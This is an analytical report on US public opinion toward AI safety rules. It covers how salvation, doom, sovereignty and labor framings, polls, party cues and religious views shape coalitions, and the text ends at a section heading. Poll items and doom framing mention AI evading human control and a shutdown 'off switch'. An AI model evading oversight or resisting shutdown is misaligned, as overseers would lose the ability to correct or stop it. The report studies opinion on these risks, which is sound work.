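# How moral framings of AI risk affect public coalitions for AI safety rules

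## What the framings are and how their effects are measured

Moral framings of AI risk are competing accounts of what is morally at stake as AI improves. Politicians, companies, unions, clergy and campaign groups use them when they argue over how far governments should regulate AI. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where much of the argument is about safety rules, meaning legal duties on AI developers such as testing before release, incident reporting, liability or limits on development. The argument is also about preemption, meaning federal law that stops states from making or enforcing their own rules.

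Framing means presenting an issue so that some considerations weigh more than others in a person's judgment, with or without new facts. Someone who already believes that AI may eliminate jobs and may also help China's army can come to different views of the same bill, depending on which worry a speaker has just raised. A framing might change how many people support safety rules, which groups support them, or both. A change in which groups support the rules is a coalition shift. It can happen without a change in total support, and the reverse is also true. Most of the difficulty in measuring the effects of framing comes from measuring coalition shifts.

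### Four framings

Salvation framing presents AI as deliverance from disease, poverty or death. Religious critics use the same language to call AI a false promise of deliverance. Government documents tend to contain a milder version. President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which departed from the Biden administration's focus on regulation, aimed to sustain American AI dominance "in order to promote human flourishing," as Axios (2025) reported. People who use this framing usually want obstacles to AI development removed. But the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, argued for guardrails in October 2025 by saying that AI tools could foster "human flourishing" but that companies were pursuing something dangerous instead.

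The institute's press release is also a clear example of doom framing, which presents AI as a possible cause of human extinction or permanent loss of human control. It named extinction among the risks and announced a call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence," meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The signatories wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. Doom framing fits naturally with bans and strict testing, but a person who takes extinction seriously could still oppose a domestic ban because it would let a less careful developer abroad build superintelligence first.

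Sovereignty framing makes AI a question of who governs, and it comes in several versions. The most familiar sets one's own nation against its rivals. In his order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Trump described a race with adversaries and concluded that American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." Eight days later Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, declared that "America must win the AI arms race." Mast was introducing a restriction. Under the bill, which the committee described in *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025), Congress would have 30 days to review, and could block, sales of advanced AI chips to China and five other countries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on January 21, 2026.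 So within a fortnight two leading members of one party drew opposite lessons from the same race. (Export controls bind sellers of chips and are not safety rules in the strict sense, so support for them is weak evidence of support for testing or liability.)

Other versions set states against the federal government, or the public against companies. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee wrote in a 2025 paper, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, that a "single state should not have the power to set AI rules" for the whole country. Defenders of state laws can also appeal to rightful authority to argue the opposite. In the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026, which the Future of Life Institute lists among its open letters, a coalition warned against "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions." The coalition was describing a future where companies race to replace people.

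Labor framing presents AI as a threat to jobs, wages and the dignity of work. In September 2026 Sean O'Brien, president of the Teamsters union, praised Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) for its focus on "the dignity of work." The bill would require the companies that benefit most from AI to invest in workers through a dedicated federal trust fund, according to Kelly's office in *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). A month later Senator Ron Wyden spoke of "the looming fear of AI job losses" and proposed longer unemployment benefits, up to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Neither measure requires anyone to test a model before release, so a message about jobs could fully succeed in moving people toward the policies it recommends and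 still do nothing for safety rules.

Opponents of strict rules talk about jobs too. Leading the Future is an industry-backed super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections. Its leaders promised to back candidates who favor a national framework "that creates American jobs," according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). They presented light regulation as crucial to economic security and the race against China. Advocacy groups that urged Democrats to refuse the PAC's support cited "threats to jobs" among their reasons.

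### Changing the subject and changing the moral value

A speaker can change the subject of a message about AI risk, such as from extinction to unemployment, without changing the moral value it appeals to. The speaker can also keep the subject and change the value, for example by calling unemployment a betrayal of the Americans who built the company instead of calling it unfair. An experiment that makes only one of these changes provides little evidence about the effect of the other.

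Most experiments on AI vary the topic of a message rather than the moral value it appeals to. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative accounts of AI's effects on the environment. The positive accounts lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. This result doesn't show whether an appeal to national loyalty, for example, would have worked better than an appeal to care for nature. Changing the topic also tends to change the moral value. A paragraph about layoffs will usually carry some idea of fairness, and one about extinction some idea of harm, so when conservatives respond differently to the two, it is hard to know whether the topic or the value caused the difference.

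Researchers usually describe the values using moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Craig Joseph and Jesse Graham developed in the 2000s. According to the theory, human morality rests on five kinds of intuition, which Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024), in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, list as care (against harm), fairness (against cheating), loyalty (against betrayal), authority (against subversion) and purity (against degradation). Everyone holds all five to some degree, but American liberals give more weight than conservatives to care and fairness, and less to loyalty, authority and purity. This difference is the basis for moral reframing, which is arguing for a position using values that the audience holds but the position's usual supporters do not stress. For example, someone might defend testing rules to conservatives as a matter of loyalty to their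 country. Moral reframing has a favorable but mixed record on other issues, and experiments with it on AI are scarce. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* comes close, using moral and nonmoral messages opposing crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms.

### What each type of study can show

A poll records what people answer at one moment. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) asked 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation." Support was strong in every country. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive, while left-right ideology made no detectable difference. Talking about risk might win support for rules, but the poll doesn't prove this, because people who dislike AI for some other reason may simply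 say both that it is a high risk and that it requires regulation.

Repeated polls can show when opinion changes. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) reports no statistically distinguishable party difference in Americans' perceived risk of losing a job to AI through 2025, but a gap of 4.2 percentage points by the first quarter of 2026. Party leaders' statements, layoffs or a change in who was using AI at work could each have caused the gap, and the trend alone cannot distinguish among these explanations.

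To isolate the effect of a message, researchers run a randomized survey experiment. A computer randomly assigns some respondents to read or watch the message and others to a control group, which sees nothing or something irrelevant. Because assignment is random, a later difference between the groups, beyond what chance would produce, must come from the message. The conclusions also depend on what researchers measure. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested political narratives about the economic effects of AI and automation on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. The narratives shifted policy preferences in the expected directions but reduced people's engagement in political mobilization, which was measured by signatures on Change.org petitions. Measuring only opinions would have missed that reduction. If researchers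 ask their questions only right after the message, they also cannot tell whether the effect lasts, so they have to survey the same people again later.

In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between hypothetical policies whose features vary at random, and researchers estimate how much each feature adds to a policy's chance of being chosen. Lundgren and Tallberg ran one alongside their poll question. Each proposal in a pair put either innovation or safety first, left control to government or to technology firms, and operated nationally or internationally. Proposals that put safety first were chosen about 56 percent of the time, against 44 percent for those that put innovation first. This 12-point gap was about four times the gap on either of the other features. The poll question about regulation could not have produced this result, because respondents could agree with it without giving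 anything up. But the experiment varied the policies and not the arguments for them, so it can show which trade-offs people would accept but not which arguments would persuade them to do so.

Campaigners mostly rely on two cheaper tools. In a message ranking, they test many messages and sort them by a score, which varies from firm to firm. The top message may still be weak, and the order among all respondents may not hold among Republicans or Catholics. There is further reason to doubt a ranking if its score depends on someone's judgment of what sounds persuasive. Political professionals did no better than laypeople at predicting which of 172 campaign messages on 21 issues would work, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). In a dial test, viewers turn a dial or drag a slider while a speech or advertisement plays,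 which gives the campaign a second-by-second record of their approval. This helps an editor decide which sentence to cut. But the test has no control group and measures only liking, and people can like a sentence without changing their minds about a bill.

### The same average, a different coalition

In a randomized experiment, the treatment effect is the difference in average response between people randomly assigned to see a message and people not shown it. If 66 percent of those who saw the message support a testing law and 63 percent of those who didn't see it do, the treatment effect is +3 percentage points. For coalitions, the difference in effects, which statisticians call an interaction, is more informative. It is the treatment effect in one group of the public minus the treatment effect in another.

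In this example with invented numbers, two parties are equal in size. Before any message, 70 percent of Party A and 56 percent of Party B support a safety rule. The table tracks 100 people from each party.

| Hypothetical message | Support in Party A | Support in Party B | Average support | Supporters from Party B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 56% | 63% | 56 of 126 |
| +3 points in both parties | 73% | 59% | 66% | 59 of 132 |
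| +6 in Party A, 0 in Party B | 76% | 56% | 66% | 56 of 132 |
| 0 in Party A, +6 in Party B | 70% | 62% | 66% | 62 of 132 |

All three messages add six supporters, a treatment effect of +3 points. A message that moves both parties equally leaves them 14 points apart. One that moves only Party A widens the gap to 20 points, because every new supporter comes from the party that already liked the rule more. One that moves only Party B cuts the gap to 8 points. An advocate who needs votes from both parties would want to know which of these happened, and couldn't tell from the average effect alone.

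### Why group differences are hard to detect

Measuring differences in effects between groups requires far larger samples than most experiments have. The statistician Andrew Gelman sets out the arithmetic in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). In an experiment where half of N people see the message, the standard error, or typical chance error, of the treatment effect is 2σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread. If the sample is split evenly between two parties, the difference in effects compares four averages, each from a quarter of the sample, and its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice as large.

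Researchers usually want 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. That requires a true effect about 2.8 standard errors from zero. On a yes-or-no question with opinion fairly evenly divided, σ is about 50 percentage points, so detecting the +3 average effect in the hypothetical takes about 8,700 people. Detecting the 6-point difference between +6 and 0 takes the same number, because the difference and its standard error are both twice those of the average effect.

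That is the favorable case, in which the message has no effect in one party. If the effects were +4.5 points in one party and +1.5 in the other, the difference would shrink to 3 points and the sample would have to be four times as large, about 35,000. With effects of +3.75 and +2.25, it would have to be sixteen times the original size, or about 139,000. Comparisons involving small groups also require larger samples. An experimenter would need around 24,000 people to find a 6-point difference in effect between a religious minority that makes up a tenth of the sample and everyone else.

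*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang 2026) is a randomized online experiment that Siyu Wang of Villanova University registered with the American Economic Association in August 2026. Wang planned for 600 to 800 participants, who first report what they expect AI to do. A computer then randomly assigns them to reflect on an economic group they identify with, to reflect on a cultural one, or to skip the reflection. With 600 participants, each arm has about 200 people, and the smallest simple effect that a comparison of two arms can detect is about 0.28 standard deviations. If each arm is split into two equal identity groups of 100, the smallest detectable difference in effects between those groups is twice as large, about 0.56. That is 28 percentage points on the yes-or-no scale used above, compared with 6 in the hypothetical. With 800 participants, the two thresholds fall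 only to 0.24 and 0.49.

Wang's main outcome is how participants divide a $100 donation among four organizations. The secondary outcome is support for policies on economic inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination, none of which is a safety rule. The trial may well provide some evidence on whether people approach AI as workers or as members of a cultural camp, but it is too small to detect a coalition shift of ordinary size. The registry showed no results in late October 2026, about a week before the experiment's planned end on November 1.

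*Us vs Them* (Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini, 2026) used a related design with 12,960 Americans. Before any policy questions, some participants chose which economic group people like them found most threatening, from a list that included big business and trade union activists. Others chose from a list of cultural groups, such as evangelicals and supporters of Black Lives Matter. The control group answered the policy questions first. Nobody received any news or argument, yet disagreement between the opposing groups rose by 8 to 35 percent, depending on the issue. Some people with mixed views, conservative on culture and progressive on economics or the reverse, switched sides. If the three arms were about equal in size, a sample this large can detect a difference in effects of roughly 0.12 standard deviations, equivalent to the 6 points in the hypothetical. None of the ten issues was AI,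 so the result is a reason to look for realignment over AI but not evidence that it has happened.

Smaller studies still often report group differences, partly because of a common mistake. Researchers find a significant effect among Democrats but not among Republicans, and conclude that the message works only on Democrats. The statistics blog Data Colada lists this mistake among the reasons so many published tests of interactions seem to succeed. Suppose the estimates are +5 and +2 points, each with a standard error of 2. Only the first is significant, but the difference between them is 3 points with a standard error of 2.8, which chance could easily produce. Significant differences from small samples also tend to be too large. Gelman gives the example of an experiment with 80 percent power to detect its average effect, where the true difference between groups is half the size of that effect.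 The experiment has a 10 percent chance of detecting the difference, and when it does, the estimate is on average more than three times too large.

Using simulated respondents instead of people does not solve this problem. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) tested 30 subgroup differences across five replicated experiments. Among the human participants, two were statistically distinguishable from zero, and about 1.5 would be expected by chance alone. AI simulations built from interviews with those participants matched the direction of one of the two and produced eight more that were not found among the humans. The researchers note that the human samples may have been too small to reveal some real differences, but a campaign that used simulations to choose its message for evangelicals could still be relying on a difference that does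 not exist among real people.

Group differences may also be hard to find because they are small. In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. They found small effects regardless of who sent the ad or which party the viewer belonged to. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock argues more generally that persuasive information moves people in the same direction by about the same amount. If that holds for AI, the even message in the table is the normal case, and framings will add supporters without changing the coalition much. But Coppock's claim is about information, and Gennaioli and colleagues moved groups further apart without providing any, by reminding people whose side they were on. A message about AI can both inform people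 and remind them of their side, so there is good reason to expect groups to move in parallel after a plain account of the risks, but less reason to expect it once the speaker names an enemy.

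## What polls show about party differences

If a plain account of the risks moves both parties by about the same amount, the coalition behind safety rules depends mostly on how much each party already supported them. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans in the United States have backed AI regulation in polls with quite different wording, but the gap between the parties has ranged from zero to 22 percentage points. Much of that variation seems to come from what the pollsters asked.

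### Support before anyone reads a message

Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 91 percent considered AI guardrails important and 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. EconoTimes does not break the results down by party, but support this broad must include many people from both parties. If three in ten respondents were Republicans, more than half of them must have supported the standards, even if everyone else did too.

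In September 2026, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research surveyed adults about goals instead of laws. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control and protecting American workers. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Respondents didn't have to support a particular law or choose between goals, and about half of the same adults also said that promoting innovation was highly important.

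The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. It put the question to 1,320 adults between June 16 and July 19, 2026, using a panel recruited by random sampling. In the results, which appear in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68 percent said "too little," including 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans. With a sample of this size, chance could move the 22-point gap by about 7 points in either direction, so the gap is real. (The center's spring survey has two published figures for independents who said "too little." The press release gives 72 percent. The later tables, which count people who named no party as independents, give 61 percent.)

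A University of Massachusetts Amherst poll from April 2025 showed a smaller gap. In *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues report that 58 percent of a nationally representative sample wanted the government to regulate AI strictly, including 66 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. They describe the parties as being "of one mind," partly because party made no significant difference once they controlled for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age. But ideology is much of what separates the parties, so controlling for it removes part of the difference that a coalition builder has to deal with.

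The parties looked closest in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters that the institute ran on June 10 and 11. Support for regulatory guardrails was 82 percent among Democrats and 77 percent among Republicans, and support for mandatory safety tests before release was 72 percent in both parties. Cawley (2026) reported these figures in *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*, on the business technology site Tech.co. Respondents came from the opt-in online panels of a company called Cint. The institute is also an advocacy group, founded to understand public opinion and advocate for responsible AI policies, according to its launch announcement in the Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* (2023).

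The institute's questions, which it published in full, lean toward regulation, though an advocate's poll can still be accurate. The guardrails figure comes from a choice between two options. One required companies to take safety measures, including steps to prevent AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control. The other imposed no regulation and put all responsibility for illegal activity on users. Voters chose the first by 78 percent to 8. Anyone who hadn't thought about AI before had just read a short piece of doom framing, so the result isn't really a measure of opinion before people hear a message. The institute's most popular item, a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, drew 86 percent agreement but specified no mechanism or cost. At the low end, 59 percent supported federal national-security testing of the most capable models.

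The AI Policy Institute also calls the party differences negligible, but its sample is too small to establish that. It interviewed about 339 Republicans. If it interviewed a similar number of Democrats, chance alone could easily produce or hide a gap of 8 to 10 points. Republicans were more supportive than Democrats of national-security testing (65 percent to 56) and cybersecurity requirements (71 to 65), while Democrats were more supportive of government-led standards (67 to 61). Advocates might cite this pattern as evidence that security language appeals to Republicans, but each difference is small enough to be noise.

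| Position | Source and date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require safety tests before release | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Prefer mandatory standards to no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| Government should strictly regulate AI | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |

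The gap between the parties is widest on questions about the government's record. In the summer of 2026 that record belonged largely to the Trump administration, so a Democrat could answer "too little" partly out of dislike for the president, while a Republican could answer "about right" and still support a testing law. The polls also differ in date and sampling, so the table can't prove that wording caused the differences. But it is a good reason not to treat a difference between the gaps on two separate questions as a trend.

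### Who should regulate, and who can be trusted to do it

A person can want a rule and doubt that the government will write or enforce it well. In May 2026, 77 percent of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). A Fox News poll in January found that 63 percent of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. If opinion changed little between the two polls, at least 40 percent of voters held both views.

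Republicans are more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI effectively, although Democrats are more likely to support rules. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports on a March 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 3,605 adults, in which 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively. Democrats had more trust in the European Union, at 54 percent, than in the United States. A third of Republicans trusted the EU.

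Each party's trust in the government to regulate AI probably depends on who is in office. The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that Democrats had greater doubts about government regulation in a February 2026 survey, and describes this as a reversal. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* also describes Democrats and independents as skeptical and Republicans as divided. Yet overall distrust has been largely steady since 2023, according to Fox News. These polls suggest that distrust shifted from Republicans toward Democrats while its overall level stayed about the same. If so, the coalition would have changed without any new argument about AI.

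Answers about which institution should regulate AI depend heavily on the choices offered. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in February and March 2026 whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52 percent chose the federal government, 15 percent chose the states, and a third weren't sure. The share choosing the states was 15 percent in both parties. In late 2025, Fox News gave voters a longer list, and they split among the tech industry (28 percent), state governments (26 percent), Congress (24 percent) and the president (11 percent).

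People who want the federal government to lead on AI regulation may still not want it to preempt state laws. Only 16 percent of the AI Policy Institute's respondents, and 20 percent of Republicans, would bar states from regulating AI. Half would let states act until Congress passes a law, and another 20 percent would let them set their own rules indefinitely. Opponents of state laws can therefore accurately cite the majority for federal leadership, and defenders can accurately cite the low support for preemption. The large number of undecided people in the Annenberg survey also suggests that sovereignty framing could sway more people here than on whether to have rules at all, where most people already have an opinion.

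### Salience and the November midterms

AI had modest salience, meaning importance to people compared with other issues, in autumn 2026. From October 8 to 12, AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues mattered most to their vote. EconoTimes reported that 35 percent included AI among the most important, compared with 85 percent for the economy, 84 percent for the cost of living, 69 percent for health care and 64 percent for the war with Iran.

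Far fewer voters named AI when they had to pick a single issue. In a September poll by the *New York Times* and Siena, less than 1 percent named AI or data centers, according to Scanlon (2026), in *Washington Letter*. The *Times* noted that warnings from AI executives had changed the news after its interviews but before publication, so the number may have risen since. The two figures can both be right, because about a third of adults cared about AI as one issue among several, while hardly anyone was choosing a candidate mainly because of it.

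Voters' clearest complaint was about data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes a change from cautious optimism to outright opposition. In September 2025, a Heatmap poll found the public about evenly split, with 44 percent in support. A year later, the New York Times/Siena poll that Scanlon reported found that 61 percent of voters opposed building data centers for AI.

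Exit polls in November suggest that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important one, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Most people who opposed a data center in their community voted for Democrats. In Ohio's Senate race, where data centers were a campaign issue, opponents of local construction voted for Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who defeated Senator Jon Husted (CBS News, 2026).

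CBS News concluded that opposition to data centers helped Democratic candidates. It may have, but exit polls can't separate that effect from ordinary party loyalty. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 69 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans opposed data centers in their area, so opponents would have leaned Democratic in November even if nobody had changed a vote over the issue. Most Republicans in the exit polls also opposed data centers, but they mostly voted for Republican candidates.

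Opposition to data centers is also weak evidence of demand for safety rules. In a March Pew poll that Scanlon cites, 39 percent of respondents said data centers were mostly bad for the environment, and 38 percent said they were mostly bad for home energy costs. A law on testing models would address neither complaint. The AI Policy Institute did find some connection between opposition and demand for rules. In its polling, 57 percent of voters preferred a local ban to a data center with no AI-specific rules, while only 38 percent preferred a ban to a data center with guardrails. But those guardrails combined safety requirements with transparency rules and job protections such as retraining, so the 19-point drop could reflect concern about jobs as much as concern about dangerous models.

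### Whether AI is becoming partisan

The best-known evidence that AI has escaped partisanship is a poll that still found a wide party gap on AI regulation. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 election, would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas. The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said Harris would have done better on AI regulation. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the issues tested. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points.

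A question that names two presidential candidates invites people to defend their own, so a large gap between the parties was almost guaranteed. The more informative result may be that 22 percent of people in each party expected Harris and Trump to do about equally well on AI, compared with 6 or 7 percent on immigration. Other polls also show that neither party has a clear advantage on the issue yet. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 51 percent of registered voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46 percent chose Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. Voters on both sides can still be strongly loyal when the electorate as a whole is evenly split, and 84 percent of Republicans in that poll chose their own party.

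The Axios Harris survey of corporate reputations, published in May 2026, looks more like the start of a divide. According to The Washington Times (2026), 44 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The party gap moved in the same direction for Nvidia, Meta and X. The newspaper's figures, including the 35 percent of Democrats who had become more positive about AI, don't support its claim that Democrats have almost no favorable view of AI companies.

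Anthropic was the exception, with a gap of only 1 point. Earlier in the year, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products after the company refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute might have kept Republicans from warming to Anthropic as they did to its competitors, but the survey first included the company in 2026, so there is no earlier score for comparison.

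Democrats and Republicans can grow further apart in how they see AI companies without growing further apart on rules. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in both its spring and summer surveys. Between the two, the share who said the government had done too little rose from 77 to 80 percent among Democrats and from 53 to 58 percent among Republicans. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance, but they give no sign that Republicans are turning against regulation. Opposition to local data centers rose clearly, by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. The parties moved in parallel, much as Coppock's account of persuasion would predict.

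Polling over a longer period than four months shows a different pattern. Pew has asked since 2021 whether people feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Anderson and Bishop report that concern among Democrats rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in June 2025. Among Republicans it fell by 9 points after 2023, to 50 percent. The near-equality in 2025 therefore reflects two trends crossing rather than a settled consensus. A year later, 61 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's poll were more concerned than excited. The samples differ, so this poll doesn't strictly extend Pew's series, but the result is what one would expect if the trends had continued.

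On other measures, the gap between the parties varies with the kind of harm. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that concern about AI's environmental impact rose from 41 to 53 percent in the year to September 2026, with much of the increase among Democrats. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, Democrats were 21 points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to harm the environment and 16 points more likely to expect it to harm employment. The difference was 9 points for both children's safety online and privacy. In the spring, the same share of each party, 57 percent, expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research.

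The party gap in fears of catastrophe is toward the smaller end of this range. In 2025, 60 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans told Eichen and colleagues that they believed AI would threaten the future of humanity. In late May 2026, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov 2026). So a speaker who uses labor framing starts with an audience that is already somewhat divided by party, while one who uses doom framing or talks hopefully about cures starts with a less divided audience. These starting points don't show how either party would respond. For example, fewer Republicans are worried about jobs now, so more of them could become worried.

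Opinion about AI companies and about whom to trust has become more partisan, but opinion about whether to have safety rules mostly hasn't, at least through the summer of 2026. It may yet do so, because most voters have heard little from their parties about specific rules and few rank the issue highly.

### How party cues could change the picture

A party cue is a signal of where a party or its leaders stand. People may follow it as a shortcut, reasonably assuming that politicians who share their values have studied the bill. They may also follow it out of loyalty, because agreeing with the other side feels like betrayal. In either case, voters can change position without hearing any new facts about the policy.

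In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed how strongly party endorsements can affect people's views on policy. He gave university students a description of either a generous or a harsh welfare program. Without party information, liberals preferred the generous program and conservatives the harsh one. When Cohen told other students which program their party's lawmakers supported, they mostly followed the party, even when this meant that liberals endorsed the harsh program and conservatives the generous one. They still believed that the details of the policy had decided their view. The study covered only university students and a program that nobody was debating outside the laboratory. But AI regulation resembles that situation more than abortion or gun control does, since many people have no long-held position on it.

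Trump's statements are the nearest thing to a party cue on AI so far. Ortutay and Sanders report that he has opposed slowing AI development because of concern about China. Republicans don't seem to have followed him far. A majority of them told Annenberg that the government had done too little, and their opposition to data centers rose sharply even though Trump wants more AI infrastructure. Perhaps the cue is weak on this issue, or many Republicans haven't noticed it. Trump's position may also have lowered Republican support before the spring survey, in which case the polls would show no later fall even though the cue had an effect.

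Only an experiment could distinguish these explanations, and none of the AI studies mentioned so far includes one that attaches a party or leader to a safety rule. Annenberg's question about Harris and Trump can't distinguish them because it named both politicians and had no comparison group that judged the same policy without them. A suitable experiment would describe the same testing law to everyone and tell a random half that Trump supports it. Suppose his name raised Republican support by 6 points and lowered Democratic support by 6. Average support would stay the same, but the gap between the parties would change by 12 points. On the assumptions used earlier for a yes-or-no question, detecting that change would take about 2,200 people, fewer than half the number Pew interviewed in June 2025.

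## Religious groups and the language of salvation

Bishops and pastors give political cues, as politicians do, but religious cues can cross party lines, which a party leader's usually can't. American Catholics vote for both parties in large numbers, white evangelicals are mostly Republicans, and Black Protestants are mostly Democrats. If church leaders persuaded their members that AI companies need legal limits, the coalition for safety rules could change without either party changing its position. Several churches now have positions on AI, but there is much less evidence that churchgoers' views of AI rules depend on what their leaders say.

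### Deliverance and idolatry

The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz backs AI companies, titled a 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. Later that year, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he described deaths that AI could have prevented as a form of murder. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI might fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Their essays promise release from evils that people have always had to accept, which makes them a form of salvation framing even though neither man appeals to God. The promise also makes delay look worse, because if a model will help cure a cancer, each month of testing means more deaths.

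That argument counts against any rule that slows development, but its strength depends on how likely the model is to do serious harm. Amodei treats the risks as the main obstacle to the benefits, and someone who agrees with him could support testing to get the cures.

Religious critics use the language of salvation to reject the promise that AI will save people. In *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025), two Vatican departments called it idolatry to put a human artifact in God's place. They added that AI could be more seductive than the idols mocked in the psalms, which have mouths but cannot speak, because AI at least seems to speak. Yaffee (2026), in *‘No machine bears the image of God’*, reports that the Alabama Baptists' State Board of Missions made a similar point, reminding believers that AI is a tool and does not supersede faith in God or the Bible.

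Religious opposition to idolizing AI doesn't clearly imply support for any particular law. Idolatry is a fault in the worshipper, and churches have their own remedies for it, mainly preaching and worship. A law requiring developers to test models for dangerous capabilities wouldn't make people less likely to worship them, so a congregation could agree with a sermon against idolatry and still have no opinion about the law. The related charge that AI companies are usurping God's place is more relevant to regulation, because a government could limit those companies' power.

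### End-times readings

Some Christians see AI as a sign of the last days. Revelation 13 describes a speaking image of a beast and a mark that people need to buy or sell, which helps explain why talking machines and digital payments attract this reading. How believers should respond is less clear.

Believers who think God has already determined how history ends might do nothing about AI risk, because a law on AI testing can look pointless to them. The closest evidence comes from climate change. In *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance to Addressing Global Climate Change* (2013), the political scientists David Barker and David Bearce found that Americans who believed in the Second Coming were less likely than others to support government action on global warming, even after allowing for party and ideology. They reasoned that people who expect a short future have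 less to gain from making sacrifices now for later benefits. This reasoning applies less well to AI, because many of the harms people fear would come within years.

Believers might also resist AI without supporting safety rules. A person who thinks chatbots are demonic may refuse to use them and still distrust any authority powerful enough to control them. In the *Left Behind* novels, the best-known evangelical fiction about the end times, the Antichrist rises to power as secretary-general of the United Nations. The investor Peter Thiel applied a similar idea to AI in June 2025, when he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that the Antichrist would take over the world by talking constantly about existential risk and the need to regulate it. Anyone who accepts that view will take doom framing as a reason to distrust the person who uses it. This audience would probably be less receptive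 to an international treaty than to an American testing law, though that is a guess.

The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, has taken a calmer view of the end times. According to The Pathway (2023), a Missouri Baptist newspaper, the denomination resolved in 2023 to approach AI with "eschatological hope" (hope about the end of history), neither embracing it uncritically nor rejecting it out of fear. On this view, confidence about how history ends leaves believers free to take part in ordinary politics in the meantime.

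### Human dignity and the Catholic bishops

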